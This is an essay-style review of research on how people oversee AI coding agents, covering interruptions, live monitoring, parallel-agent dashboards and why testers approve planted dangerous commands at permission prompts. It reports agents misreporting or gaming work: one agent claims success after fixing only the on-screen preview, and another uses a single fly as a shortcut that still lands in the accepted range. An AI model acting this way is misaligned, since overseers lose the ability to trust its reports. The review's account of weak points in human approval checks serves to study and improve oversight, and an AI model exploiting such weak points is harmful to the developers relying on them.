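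DeLine and Parnin (2010), in *Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks*, tested ways to help programmers resume their work and measured both whether they succeeded and how long they took. Their survey of 371 programmers showed that people relied heavily on notes. In a laboratory experiment, they compared note-taking alone with two automatic records of the programmer's activity. One summarized it by the names of the parts of the program involved, and the other listed it in chronological order with snippets of code. Programmers with either record completed their tasks at twice the success rate of those with only notes, and they strongly preferred the chronological record.

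That is encouraging for agent products, which can produce such a record automatically. But the programmers were looking at their own actions, so the record could remind them why they had taken each one. A record of an agent's actions cannot remind a developer who was away of the reasons behind them.

### Measuring a correct return to an agent's work

Success is harder to define when the agent has changed the work in the meantime. *Omo* (Hapuarachchi and Edwards, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks an agent to make a worksheet program preserve line breaks, both on screen and in PDF files, and then goes to a meeting. An hour later the agent reports success, but it has fixed only the on-screen preview. The person can find the right window in seconds and still not know that the PDF files haven't been fixed.

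Hapuarachchi and Edwards distinguish three things a product can do: keep the agent running, help the person find their work again, and help them recover the goal, the relevant change and a sensible next action. They think existing tools do the first well and leave the last to the user. Their software, Omo, gives each piece of agent work a fixed location. One version uses rooms in Minecraft, where wall screens show live agent sessions. The other puts rooms and desks inside a code editor. They hope that returning to a familiar place will remind people what they meant to do there.

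They have not tested this yet, but they plan a study in which participants would learn several small projects, leave, and come back after a short break and again the next day. Participants would return to find that an agent had asked a question, made an incomplete fix or changed something unexpected. Each participant would use a list of clearly named sessions, a fixed, flat layout of workspaces, and an Omo room, all with access to the same code and text.

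A person would count as having returned correctly only if they stated the goal, described what the agent had changed and gave it a sensible next instruction. The researchers would record unsafe instructions separately. This is a much better standard than speed. The people in Wolter and colleagues' voice-agent experiment who came back from a game and just ended the conversation would fail it, and so would someone who remembers the goal perfectly but has not noticed what the agent did.

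A person can explain a change without finding the fault in it. The developer could say that customers should get back what they paid, and that the agent has added a refund function and a database column. If she then tells the agent to prepare the release, she passes unless the scorer knows about the list price. The planned incomplete fixes would supply some known faults of this kind. If the researchers report how many of these faults people notice after the short break and after a day, they will come close to measuring how absence affects the catch rate. However, people would also have had more practice by the next day, which could hide some of their forgetting.

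Hapuarachchi and Edwards describe ways their idea could fail. A familiar desk might make someone feel that they understand work they have not checked. They also cite experiments in which walking through a doorway made people forget things, and one in which returning to the original room did not restore the memory.

### Faster work with no more typing errors

Interruptions don't always lower the quality of work. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008), 48 people, most of them German university students, played a personnel manager returning from holiday to a full inbox. Each answered three batches of 12 emails using a fact sheet. In two of the batches, a "supervisor" interrupted every two minutes with a question by telephone or instant message. Some questions were about personnel matters and others were about unrelated topics, such as how many hot dogs to order for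 240 employees.

The researchers subtracted the time spent on the interruptions themselves:

| | No interruptions | Questions on the same topic | Questions on other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes for 12 emails | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Average errors in emails | 1.94 | 1.93 | 1.84 |
| Words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Stress (scale of 1 to 20) | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |

People worked about a tenth faster when they were interrupted, but they reported more stress, frustration and effort. Mark and colleagues think people speed up to make up for the time they expect to lose. They also wrote shorter emails, which probably explains part of the time saved. The researchers counted greetings and courteous words to score politeness, and found that the emails were no less polite.

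The result on errors is less reassuring than it looks, because the researchers counted spelling mistakes, typos and slips such as a misspelled name, but do not report whether the emails gave the right answers. An email that told an employee the wrong number of overtime hours would not have raised the error count if its German was correct. Participants also had little to forget, because an email took about two minutes and the facts were on a sheet of paper.

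The experiment is still good evidence against the idea that interruptions make all work worse. It also suggests a risk for people who supervise agents. A developer who is behind after her meeting can make up time by reading less of the agent's code, just as the students wrote shorter emails. This is a guess, because Mark and colleagues did not study reviewing, but nothing in their results suggests that she would notice the difference in quality.

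### Carrying out steps and judging another's work

The closest evidence suggests that a developer's tendency to lose her place is fairly separate from her tendency to overlook an agent's errors, but none of the experiments described here measured both in the same people. If the two were linked, the large literature on people's own slips would help predict how well they review an agent's work.

In the UNRAVEL task, an interruption of a few seconds of typing tripled the rate at which students chose the wrong step but did not affect the accuracy of their judgements about what was on the screen. The difficulty of a step also affected the two kinds of error differently. Students made many more wrong judgements at N, where they had to search through the alphabet in their heads, than at R, where they named a colour, but they lost their place about equally often at both. Judging a letter is much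 simpler than judging a billing function, so interruptions might still affect the harder judgement.

Studies of more realistic judgements have also mostly found no harm from interruptions. *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* reports three experiments that failed to show an effect on diagnosis. In *Accuracy Screening for ST Elevation Myocardial Infarction in a Task-switching Simulation*, emergency physicians listened to a medical student describe a patient, then had to stop and check a heart tracing for signs of a heart attack. Switching tasks had no measurable link to how accurately they read the tracing, although the researchers had expected one. *The effect of interruption on the decision-making process* found no overall harm to the choices people made after an interruption. It suggests that people remembered part of what they had learned before the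 break and used it afterward.

The heart tracing and the approval prompt that the developer received in the corridor both required a judgement in the middle of something else. A physician can interpret a tracing on its own, but the developer saw only a command on her phone, and whether it was right depended on a plan she could not see.

That difference may explain why interruptions seem to harm some judgements and spare others. One of the emergency physicians' clinical errors was an order for metoclopramide, a common nausea drug, for a patient with Parkinson's disease. The order looks normal to anyone who isn't thinking about the patient's illness, just as the agent's refund code looks normal to anyone who isn't thinking about discounts. On this view, an absence is dangerous when the reviewer has to remember the standard for judging the work, and fairly harmless when the standard is on the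 screen. The diagnosis experiments are some evidence against this, because a diagnosis also depends on remembering what one has learned about the patient. The physicians' results also rest on only 27 errors. The hypothesis is still reasonable, but nobody in these studies set out to test it.

The same people might still be prone to both kinds of mistake. In the first UNRAVEL experiment, some students never lost their place, while others lost it on as many as 18% of steps. The emergency physicians made 19% fewer prescribing errors for each additional 10 points they scored on a 75-point test of working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while doing something else. Reviewing code also takes working memory, so the people who lose their place most often may well miss more of an agent's errors.

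Losing one's place can also directly cause a reviewer to miss an error, because a careful review is a series of steps. Suppose a colleague asks the developer a question while she is going through the changed files one by one. She answers in five seconds, then resumes one file too far down without noticing. If the refund calculation is in the file she skipped, she never sees it. The meeting could not have caused this mistake, because she left for it before starting her review.

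## What people do while the agent works

The developer in the refund example had a meeting to go to. Otherwise, she could have watched the agent or started something else. Watching seems more careful because she could see the agent pick the list price and stop it, but how much this protects her depends on how much of the agent's work she can follow.

### Watching or leaving

In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied waits of roughly 15 seconds to several minutes. They interviewed 12 engineers, designers and researchers at a large technology company, all daily users of agents, and asked them to walk through their last two or three waits.

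The interviewees rarely knew how long a wait would be. One said an agent might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour", which makes it hard to pick something else to do. Pu and colleagues had a language model predict the length of each run, but its estimates were too inaccurate to use and tended to be too high.

Ten of the 12 said they often watched the agent to catch errors or wrong assumptions. Sometimes this worked. One of them saw that an agent was "looking at the wrong folder" and stopped it. But most described the traces as illegible, and one person who couldn't evaluate what the agent was doing said "I basically trust it". Another watched for the end of a run but regularly missed it.

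Eleven of the 12 people also switched to other work during waits, and seven picked up their phones or opened social media, so at least six did both. They often stayed on the other task longer than they intended. Some opened a new chat to plan their next request, but it had none of the context from the run they had left.

These answers differ from those in the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, where developers said they rarely monitored agents live. Part of the difference may be because "watch" can mean reading every step or just keeping a window open on the second screen. Both studies relied on what people remembered doing.

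Leaving an agent to work also differs from the interruptions in the laboratory experiments, where people could forget the first task until it came back. An agent may finish, stall or ask a question at any moment, so someone who switches to email still has to monitor it. "Your vigilance is everywhere," one person told Pu and colleagues. If that is common, the resumption lag doesn't capture all of the disruption, because some of it occurs while people are still away from the task.

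### A side chat for the wait

Pu and colleagues then built Sidecar, a second chat that sits beside the agent's own in the same browser tab. It can read the conversation, the trace and the unfinished work, but not change them. People can ask it questions or draft their next request while the agent continues. One short list under the chat shows choices the agent has made that the user's request left open, and another suggests directions to explore. In an example with a tool for planning shared dinners, the first list includes the formula the agent chose for the number of dishes, with the code behind it. "Refund amount: list price" would belong on the same kind of list, if the software picked it out.

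Sixteen people tried Sidecar. Eight made short promotional videos and eight built small web tools, working about 15 minutes with Sidecar and 15 without it. The task descriptions were vague on purpose. During waits, people could do whatever they normally would, as long as they kept the agent's page open. The researchers logged 119 waits, and the median wait was a little over a minute both with and without Sidecar.

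Without Sidecar, people left the agent's tab in 26 of 56 waits and spent 35% of their waiting time in other tabs. With it, they left in 7 of 63 waits and spent 13% of the time elsewhere. They also answered survey questions on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Median rating | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention drifted away from the task | 6 | 3 | 0.018 |
| Made progress while the agent worked | 2 | 5 | 0.004 |
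| Felt involved in what the AI was doing | 3.5 | 5 | 0.005 |
| Considered alternatives they would not have thought of | 4 | 6 | 0.021 |
| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5 | 0.003 |
| Understood what the AI was doing | 4.5 | 5 | 0.268 |
| Noticed choices they had not asked for | 5 | 6 | 0.242 |

The first five differences remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of questions, but the last two did not. So people felt more involved and thought harder, but did not reliably report understanding more. With 16 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement in understanding.

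The interviews afterward were more favourable. Six people said they had discovered unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. One saw from Sidecar what kind of game the agent was building, realized something else would be better, and intervened. Without Sidecar, the same person had not understood what the agent was doing until they saw the finished screen. Another said Sidecar revealed "places where I had to make decisions that I didn't think about". The evidence that Sidecar helps people notice gaps in their own instructions comes from remarks like these, since the closest survey question showed no reliable effect.

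Pu and colleagues did not measure error detection, as they neither planted mistakes nor counted the ones people missed. An unwanted decision is also not always an error, since the person with the game had changed their mind. Many participants said they paid more attention to Sidecar than to the code in the main chat. If the side chat had left out an important decision, they might have been less likely to find it than someone with no side chat. Five participants also mentioned novelty as a reason for their engagement, so some of it may wear off.

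People also differ in which decisions they want to see. A designer with no coding background dismissed some real gaps in an algorithm because she had deliberately left that part of the work to the agent and wanted to hear about fonts and spacing. That is a sensible way to delegate, but it would have hidden the refund error, which involves a decision about the shop's money even though it looks like a coding detail.

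### The out-of-the-loop problem

Engineers ran into a similar problem long before AI agents. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes industrial plants where computers ran a process and human operators stepped in when something went wrong. The designers had automated whatever they could and left the operators with the rest, including supervising a system that the company had installed because it did the job better than they could.

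According to Bainbridge, an operator who controls a process by hand remembers its readings and the conclusions and predictions he has already made from them, which he uses in his next decision. This knowledge takes time to build up, so manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over from a computer must act on minimal information.

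Unlike the plant operator, a developer returning to finished code can spend half an hour finding out what has happened without anything overheating in the meantime, though she may not take that time.

Citing vigilance research from 1950, Bainbridge argued that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour over a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't help, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a computer decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, the person can't check in real time that it is following its rules and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

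The half-hour limit may not apply to coding agents, because their traces show frequent activity. The argument about speed does apply, as does her warning that automatic control can hide a failure until it is too late to correct. She thought automatic systems should fail obviously, but the refund function's failure is hard to notice because its tests pass.

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris had people do a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that gives specialist advice, and then the system failed. They measured situation awareness, roughly how well someone knows what is going on and what is likely to happen next. Where awareness was low, people took longer to make decisions after the failure. How much awareness they lost depended strongly on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought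 the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, meaning that people take in less when they watch a decision than when they make it.

This supports the idea that someone can be present for a whole run and still be out of the loop. But the slower decisions came after the expert system had failed. They show that people were worse at taking over, but not whether people overlook bad advice while the system seems to be working.

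In a later experiment, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber divided a simulated control task between 30 people and a computer in various ways and included several automation failures. People recovered worse from these failures when the computer had been carrying out the task. Judging by Anthropic's analysis of Claude Code sessions, this is the part of the work that people hand to coding agents most completely.

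Drivers of automated cars have the same trouble even though they can see the road. According to data Schwarz cites, a driver may need about 15 seconds to take over from a highly automated system, and the car may not be fully steady for 40 seconds.

In *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation*, Endsley argues that as a system becomes more capable and reliable, the people overseeing it become less likely to notice critical information and less able to take over. Endsley calls this the automation conundrum. It probably applies to agents too. If nine runs out of ten are fine, most of the time spent watching is wasted, and a person who notices this will watch less.

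A system can become safer even as its human backup gets worse. According to *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, a later review by Strauch of incidents mainly in aviation found Bainbridge's ironies as valid as ever. It also found that flying had become safer, as people learned to deal with the ironies without solving them.

### Whether watching helps if nobody can follow the trace

Reading speed alone makes it hard to follow an agent live. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which coding agents produced 34 to 47 tokens per second (a token is a word or part of a word). Adults read about five tokens per second. The paper also cites an Anthropic figure of roughly 3,200 words for a single request. Reading that much at the usual 238 words a minute takes more than 13 minutes, while the median turn in GitHub Copilot lasts about one minute.

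The developer would have to find one wrong assumption in all this text while more kept arriving. More explanation may not help her. Pu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Fernandes and colleagues in which wordy reasoning traces could make people perform worse and left them poor judges of their own performance. They also cite Buell and Norton's research on the "labor illusion", in which visible signs of a computer at work raise people's opinion of the result whether or not it is any better. I worry that a person who watches an agent for ten minutes without understanding it could therefore trust the work more than someone who didn't watch, though this is a guess.

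Watching an unreadable trace probably still helps people catch obvious errors, such as a wrong folder, a repeating loop or a two-minute job that has taken twenty. It should help much less with silent defects, because people can only catch those by seeing something that would look different if the work were wrong.

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that a person can intervene effectively in an agent's work only if they already know what the agent can and cannot do, see enough of its actions, and have real control over them. Their work, for the research institute Data & Society, draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on ordinary research tasks. In their view, agent companies tend to provide the means to intervene, such as pause buttons and confirmation prompts, but neglect knowledge and observation because those are harder to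 design for.

A complete record does not give people that knowledge. Passi and Singh describe a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Of the US cities where presidents were born, it had to name the two farthest apart from west to east. To produce those two names, the agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

Passi and Singh want builders to show the few cues that reveal a failure while someone can still act on it. Their best example comes from Ryo, a researcher in the laboratory. An agent had to analyse video of a walking fruit fly and label whether a leg was on the ground or in the air at each moment. Ryo plotted the positions of the left and right front legs as two lines. A walking fly alternates its legs, so one line should rise as the other falls. If the lines don't do this, something has gone wrong, and he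 can see it in seconds without reading any code.

The refund function could have a cue like this too. The developer could learn nearly everything she needs from one line showing a real order, "paid $80, refund $100", even if she read it on her phone in a corridor.

But a cue only reveals errors that change it, and Ryo also described one that would not show in his plot. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that carelessly moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs and the plot still looks reasonable.

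In another case, the laboratory asked an agent to compare how fast flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent used one fly to represent the whole group, when it should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group. That fly happened to be close to the true average, so the answer fell within the accepted range. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent got its answer.

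Ryo's team runs agents on prepared tasks and then examines the outputs, traces and logs, so they did not catch the error by watching the agent work. The fruit fly cases are therefore good evidence of what a useful cue looks like, but weak evidence of how often a person watching live would catch an error. The team had also designed the tasks and knew what a correct analysis should look like. The developer, who may never have thought about discounted orders, would not know to ask for the line that shows one.

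### Several agents at once

Many developers start another agent while they wait for the first. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 people in a Microsoft research organization, mostly researchers and interns, who regularly ran coding agents in parallel. Eight usually ran three at a time. Their main reason was having nothing to do while a single agent worked. One participant described "pretty much always answering questions from the machine" with five or six running.

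Robotics researchers have a formula for how many machines one person can handle, a number they call fan-out. It is usually credited to Olsen and Goodrich:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long an agent can work usefully without attention. Interaction time is how long a person must spend with an agent before leaving it alone again. The person can visit other agents while the first one works, so the number of agents one person can handle is neglect time divided by interaction time, plus one for the first agent.

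Suppose an agent works for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention. The fan-out is 10/2 + 1, or 6 agents. Now suppose that the person also needs a minute on each visit to remember what the agent was doing. The interaction time becomes 3 minutes and the fan-out falls to about 4.3. Longer reorientation lowers it further:

| Reorientation per visit | Interaction time | Fan-out | Share of the person's time spent reorienting |
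|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 minutes | 6 | 0% |
| 1 minute | 3 minutes | 4.3 | 33% |
| 2 minutes | 4 minutes | 3.5 | 50% |
| 5 minutes | 7 minutes | 2.4 | 71% |

Managing several agents is probably harder in practice than the table shows. The formula assumes that agents take turns, but two can finish at once while the person is busy with a third. It also leaves no time for anything else, including breaks. Finally, it treats the time needed to reorient as fixed, although the memory-for-goals model suggests that this time should grow with the number of agents. Someone with six agents handles five other tasks before returning to the same one, and each of those tasks leaves new goals in memory that compete with the old ones.

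A more serious problem is that fan-out doesn't measure how well the person uses her time. If the developer cuts her review from two minutes to one, her fan-out rises from 6 to 11, even if she now misses the list price every time. The formula gives the number of agents she can keep busy, which may be much higher than the number she can check.

Short turns leave a person less time for each agent. If three agents each work for about a minute at a time, the person can keep them all busy only by limiting each visit to about 30 seconds. That is enough to answer a simple question but rarely enough to review code.

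### A dashboard for parallel agents

All 14 people interviewed found supervising several agents at once demanding. One, returning to an earlier window, "couldn't even remember what I had told Copilot". They coped by splitting work so agents wouldn't edit the same files, keeping notes for each task, and arranging windows so they could see every agent at a glance. They still sometimes found that an agent had been waiting for them to answer a question.

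Long and colleagues built ParallelPilot to take over some of this bookkeeping. It proposes which tasks can run at the same time and which must wait for others, records and summarizes each agent's session, and shows on a dashboard whether each agent is running, finished or in need of attention. When an agent has a question, its card on the dashboard blinks and displays the question.

Sixteen developers, most of them fairly new to parallel agents, used ParallelPilot for one project and ordinary tools for another. They had up to 20 minutes to finish six small tasks in each:

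| | Ordinary tools | ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed them (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents (1 to 7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Felt in control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Succeeded in redirecting agents (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

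Participants completed tasks 63% faster and found it much easier to keep track of the agents. The last two rows show no reliable improvement. When Long and colleagues asked which setup made the agents' output easier to verify, nine participants saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose their ordinary tools.

The experiment did not require anyone to review code. The researchers checked that each completed task matched a change in the code, but they did not measure how accurately people verified the work. A refund function that wrongly pays out the list price could have counted as a completed task. So people may have produced more good code with ParallelPilot, or more code of all kinds, including code with errors.

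Some of their comments suggest that they kept less of the work in mind when they used the dashboard. One developer spoke of "giving up my internal representation" of the work, and another noticed that they tended to keep moving forward and ask fewer follow-up questions. Two explained that switching between agents by hand had refreshed their memory, because each time they had to reconstruct what the agent was doing. The dashboard made this unnecessary. Morgan and colleagues found the same trade-off in their copying task, where people remembered less when they could look everything up.

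In terms of the fan-out formula, a dashboard helps people find the right agent and recall its task faster, but it does little to help them judge the work faster. People can use the saved minutes to run another agent, which increases output, or to read the code, which nothing in the dashboard encourages. Long and colleagues acknowledge that 20-minute sessions may understate how hard it is to recover lost context, and that they tested the planner, logs and dashboard only together.

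### When an agent should call its user back

The developers in the interviews stepped in mainly when an agent finished, asked a question, hit an error, or took much longer than expected. Questions and errors needed the quickest response but were the signals people missed most. More forceful notifications would make them harder to miss, but would also interrupt whatever else the person is doing.

Adamczyk and Bailey asked in 2004 how the effects of an interruption depend on when it comes. Pu and colleagues, citing two later studies by Iqbal and Bailey (2007 and 2008), report that interruptions are least disruptive at natural breakpoints. These are moments when a person has finished one piece of work and has not yet begun the next, such as the end of a paragraph or the sending of an email. The problem-state account of Borst and colleagues would predict the same.

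It is less clear that people should choose for themselves when to switch tasks. One person told Pu and colleagues that switching is easier when your mind goes there naturally than when something tells you to. But Katidioti and colleagues (2016), whom Pu and colleagues cite, found that interruptions from outside disrupted people less than ones they started themselves. A well-timed notification might therefore disrupt concentration less than checking on the agent every few minutes.

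With an agent, though, the timing of a message affects both the person's task and the agent's. A message that work is finished can wait for a breakpoint in the person's task, because the delay only leaves the agent idle a little longer. A question can also wait if the agent stops until it has an answer, or works on something that doesn't depend on it. If a warning concerns an action that is hard to undo, the agent should stop first, and the warning can then usually wait until the person has finished a sentence. If the agent is going to continue regardless, it has to interrupt immediately. These rules follow from weighing the harm of interrupting the person against the harm of delaying the message, but the breakpoint research predates coding agents and did not test them.

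Interrupting someone at a breakpoint is less disruptive, but it doesn't make them better informed. The developer who approved a command in the corridor could have judged the plan behind it only if the message had included the goal and the assumption in question, for example that refunds will equal the list price.

The best time for an agent to ask a question depends partly on how far it has got with the task. Asking which price to refund avoids the most rework if the agent does it after planning the refund code but before writing the code and tests with the wrong price. In the example, the developer was at her desk for at least part of that time, with her request still fresh in her mind. If the agent had asked her then, she could have answered before leaving for the meeting.

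## Why people approve dangerous actions when prompts are frequent

An approval prompt is a very short handoff. The person spends a few seconds on one line of text, often in the middle of other work. The command the developer allowed in the corridor was harmless, but a command to change the live database might have differed by only one word. If she had already allowed forty commands that morning, she might not have read that word.

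### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on this kind of lapse. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being studied. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

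143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% for testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

With so many testers, chance could have moved the overall refusal rate of 13.6% by only about two percentage points. The 5% rate among testers who had answered 50 prompts is less certain because it comes from a smaller group. Anthropic doesn't report the size of that group, but if no group's refusal rate was above 17%, it included at most about 28% of the testers. A larger share would have pulled the overall rate below 13.6%. The group therefore had at most 300 people, about 15 of whom refused.

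It is also unclear why the later testers did worse. Anthropic does not report randomizing how many prompts each person answered before the dangerous one. Testers who click quickly get through more prompts, so the group with 50 or more may have contained more hurried people from the start. That would lower the rate late in a session even if nobody's attention had declined.

The vendor counted refusals, so a tester who noticed the danger but approved anyway counts as a miss. Some may have done this, since the test environment put nothing of their own at risk. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners about permission requests in *Let the Agent Do It?*, and 82% of the 107 who answered these questions said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. People may be more careful with their own projects. On the other hand, the testers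 knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than usual. Real dangers can also be harder to spot than commands chosen to be clearly dangerous.

Anthropic published the result to justify replacing most prompts with automatic approval, so a low score for human reviewers helped its case. No independent group seems to have repeated the experiment. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not keep them safe. He asks for independent confirmation only of Anthropic's separate claims about attacks hidden in web pages and files. He also quotes a chart caption that calls the participants "paid developers", while the article's text calls them testers, so it is hard to tell how much they resemble the product's users.

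Practitioners' own reports make the direction of the result believable. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, fewer than half said they read permission requests carefully. A third said they skim, a fifth that they approve by default, and a third that they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the goal of working faster.

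Many developers who review an agent's code carefully still approve some of its actions without a close look. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to help. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Perhaps people who follow the news about agents also trust them more, but the survey can't show that.

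### Why people reject plans but not commands

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. (Salerno and colleagues cite another report that gives 93%.) Anthropic takes such a high rate as a sign that many people click by reflex. The rate alone is weak evidence for this, because if one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of them.

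Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval before starting work. So they are quite willing to say no to an agent, at least when they see a plan.

Developers may have more reasons to object to a plan than to a single command. A plan to add refunds can be safe and workable and still not be what the developer wants, because she would rather extend an existing function than write a new one. She is unlikely to have such a preference about a command to list the files in a folder. Plans probably also contain more real faults, since each one combines many decisions. Wu and colleagues asked developers why they intervene in an agent's work, and the most common reasons were that it had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. The three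 common problems are much easier to see in a plan than in a single command.

A plan also gives people more information than a prompt for a single action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of how products ask for approval, found that the most common kind of prompt, a raw command on one line, gives the user the least information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files, and in 31 of them the approval prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains, which the prompt doesn't show. Another 80 reports involved people who had turned on automatic approval, which becomes more common with experience.

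Timing probably matters too, since a plan would have reached the developer before she left for her meeting. She would also see only one plan per task but dozens of commands, and each plan matters more because it sets the direction for the rest of the work. Some people have the agent plan first because they want to review its approach, so the 39% may come from a pickier group.

These explanations could all be true at once, and the usage data don't show how much each contributes. The 39% rejection rate also doesn't measure what share of the errors in plans people catch. To compare the two kinds of approval fairly, researchers would have to plant equally serious faults in plans and in commands, and nobody seems to have done so.

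### Sensitivity and criterion

A person may approve a dangerous command because she can't tell it from a safe one, or because it looks a little suspicious but not enough for her to stop the agent. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate these two cases. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell dangerous commands from safe ones, and the criterion is how suspicious a command must look before she refuses it.

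The catch rate mixes the two. Someone who refuses every command catches all the dangerous ones without recognizing any of them. To measure sensitivity, researchers also need the false-alarm rate, which here means the share of safe commands that a person refuses. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, criticize research on sustained attention for relying on detection rates alone. The usual formula is:

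d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here d′ (pronounced "d-prime") is sensitivity, H is the catch rate and F is the false-alarm rate. The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A d′ of zero means the person is guessing.

Anthropic did not publish the testers' false-alarm rate. Suppose, purely for illustration, that early in a session they refused 3% of safe commands, which is the overall refusal rate among Claude Code's users. A catch rate of 17% then gives a d′ of −0.95 − (−1.88), or 0.93. The later catch rate of 5% is compatible with very different changes:

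| | Catch rate | Safe commands refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the session | 17% | 3% (assumed) | 0.93 |
| Late, if only the criterion changed | 5% | 0.5% | 0.93 |
| Late, if people still refused as many safe commands | 5% | 3% | 0.24 |

If only the criterion changed, the testers could recognize danger as well as before but had almost stopped refusing anything. In the last row, they had lost most of their ability to tell dangerous commands from ordinary ones, perhaps because they had stopped reading them. The remedy depends on which happened. Someone who reads the commands but rarely refuses any may need a reason to take her suspicions seriously, while someone who no longer reads them needs a rest or a different kind of prompt. Anthropic could help settle this by publishing how many ordinary prompts the testers refused early and late.

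### Habituation to a familiar box

Habituation is a weakening response to something a person encounters repeatedly. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, scanned people's brains while they looked at security warnings. Activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply after only the second exposure and kept falling with later ones. In *Tuning out security warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) ran a three-week field experiment and found that people heeded permission warnings much less as the weeks passed. The decline was much slower for warnings that kept changing their appearance, and people still heeded most of those at the end.

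An agent's approval prompts use the same box and buttons each time, even though the command changes. A developer who has become used to the box may not read the command. A new colour or layout might make her look again, but it would not help her understand what "python3 setup.py" would do.

### Declining vigilance

Attention can also fade just because a task is long. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces research on this to Mackworth, whose laboratory studies from 1948 onward showed that people become less likely to detect brief signals the longer they watch for them. Researchers still disagree about what declines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* reviews evidence that much of the change may be in people's criterion for reporting a signal, as they become less motivated and more reluctant to report one, while their ability to detect signals may hold steady.

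The classic experiments are an imperfect guide to approval prompts. Mackworth's signals disappeared if nobody noticed them, but a prompt waits for an answer, so a developer whose mind wanders for ten seconds misses nothing until she clicks.

### Rare targets

In experiments on the low-prevalence effect, by contrast, people can usually look for as long as they like, but they still miss targets that seldom appear. In a 2005 visual search experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when 50% of displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports these figures and lists later studies that found the effect with driving hazards, baggage scans and medical images.

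Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the cases the radiologists saw in that period showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a single laboratory session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in normal work. The radiologists knew the second reading was an experiment, so the two settings differed in more than how common cancer was. Evans and colleagues argue that this should, if anything, have narrowed the gap, because people should try harder when they believe the patients are real.

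People also seem more likely to miss a particular kind of target when that kind is rare. Players of a phone game who looked for 78 kinds of illegal item found 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A developer who sees slightly wrong commands every day may therefore still miss a command that deletes customer data, which she might see once in her career.

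Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that when targets are rare, people usually make fewer false alarms as well as fewer hits. This suggests that they need more evidence before they report a target, and that they tend to stop searching sooner. Both habits are reasonable when almost nothing is wrong, but they become a problem when the rare miss is very harmful.

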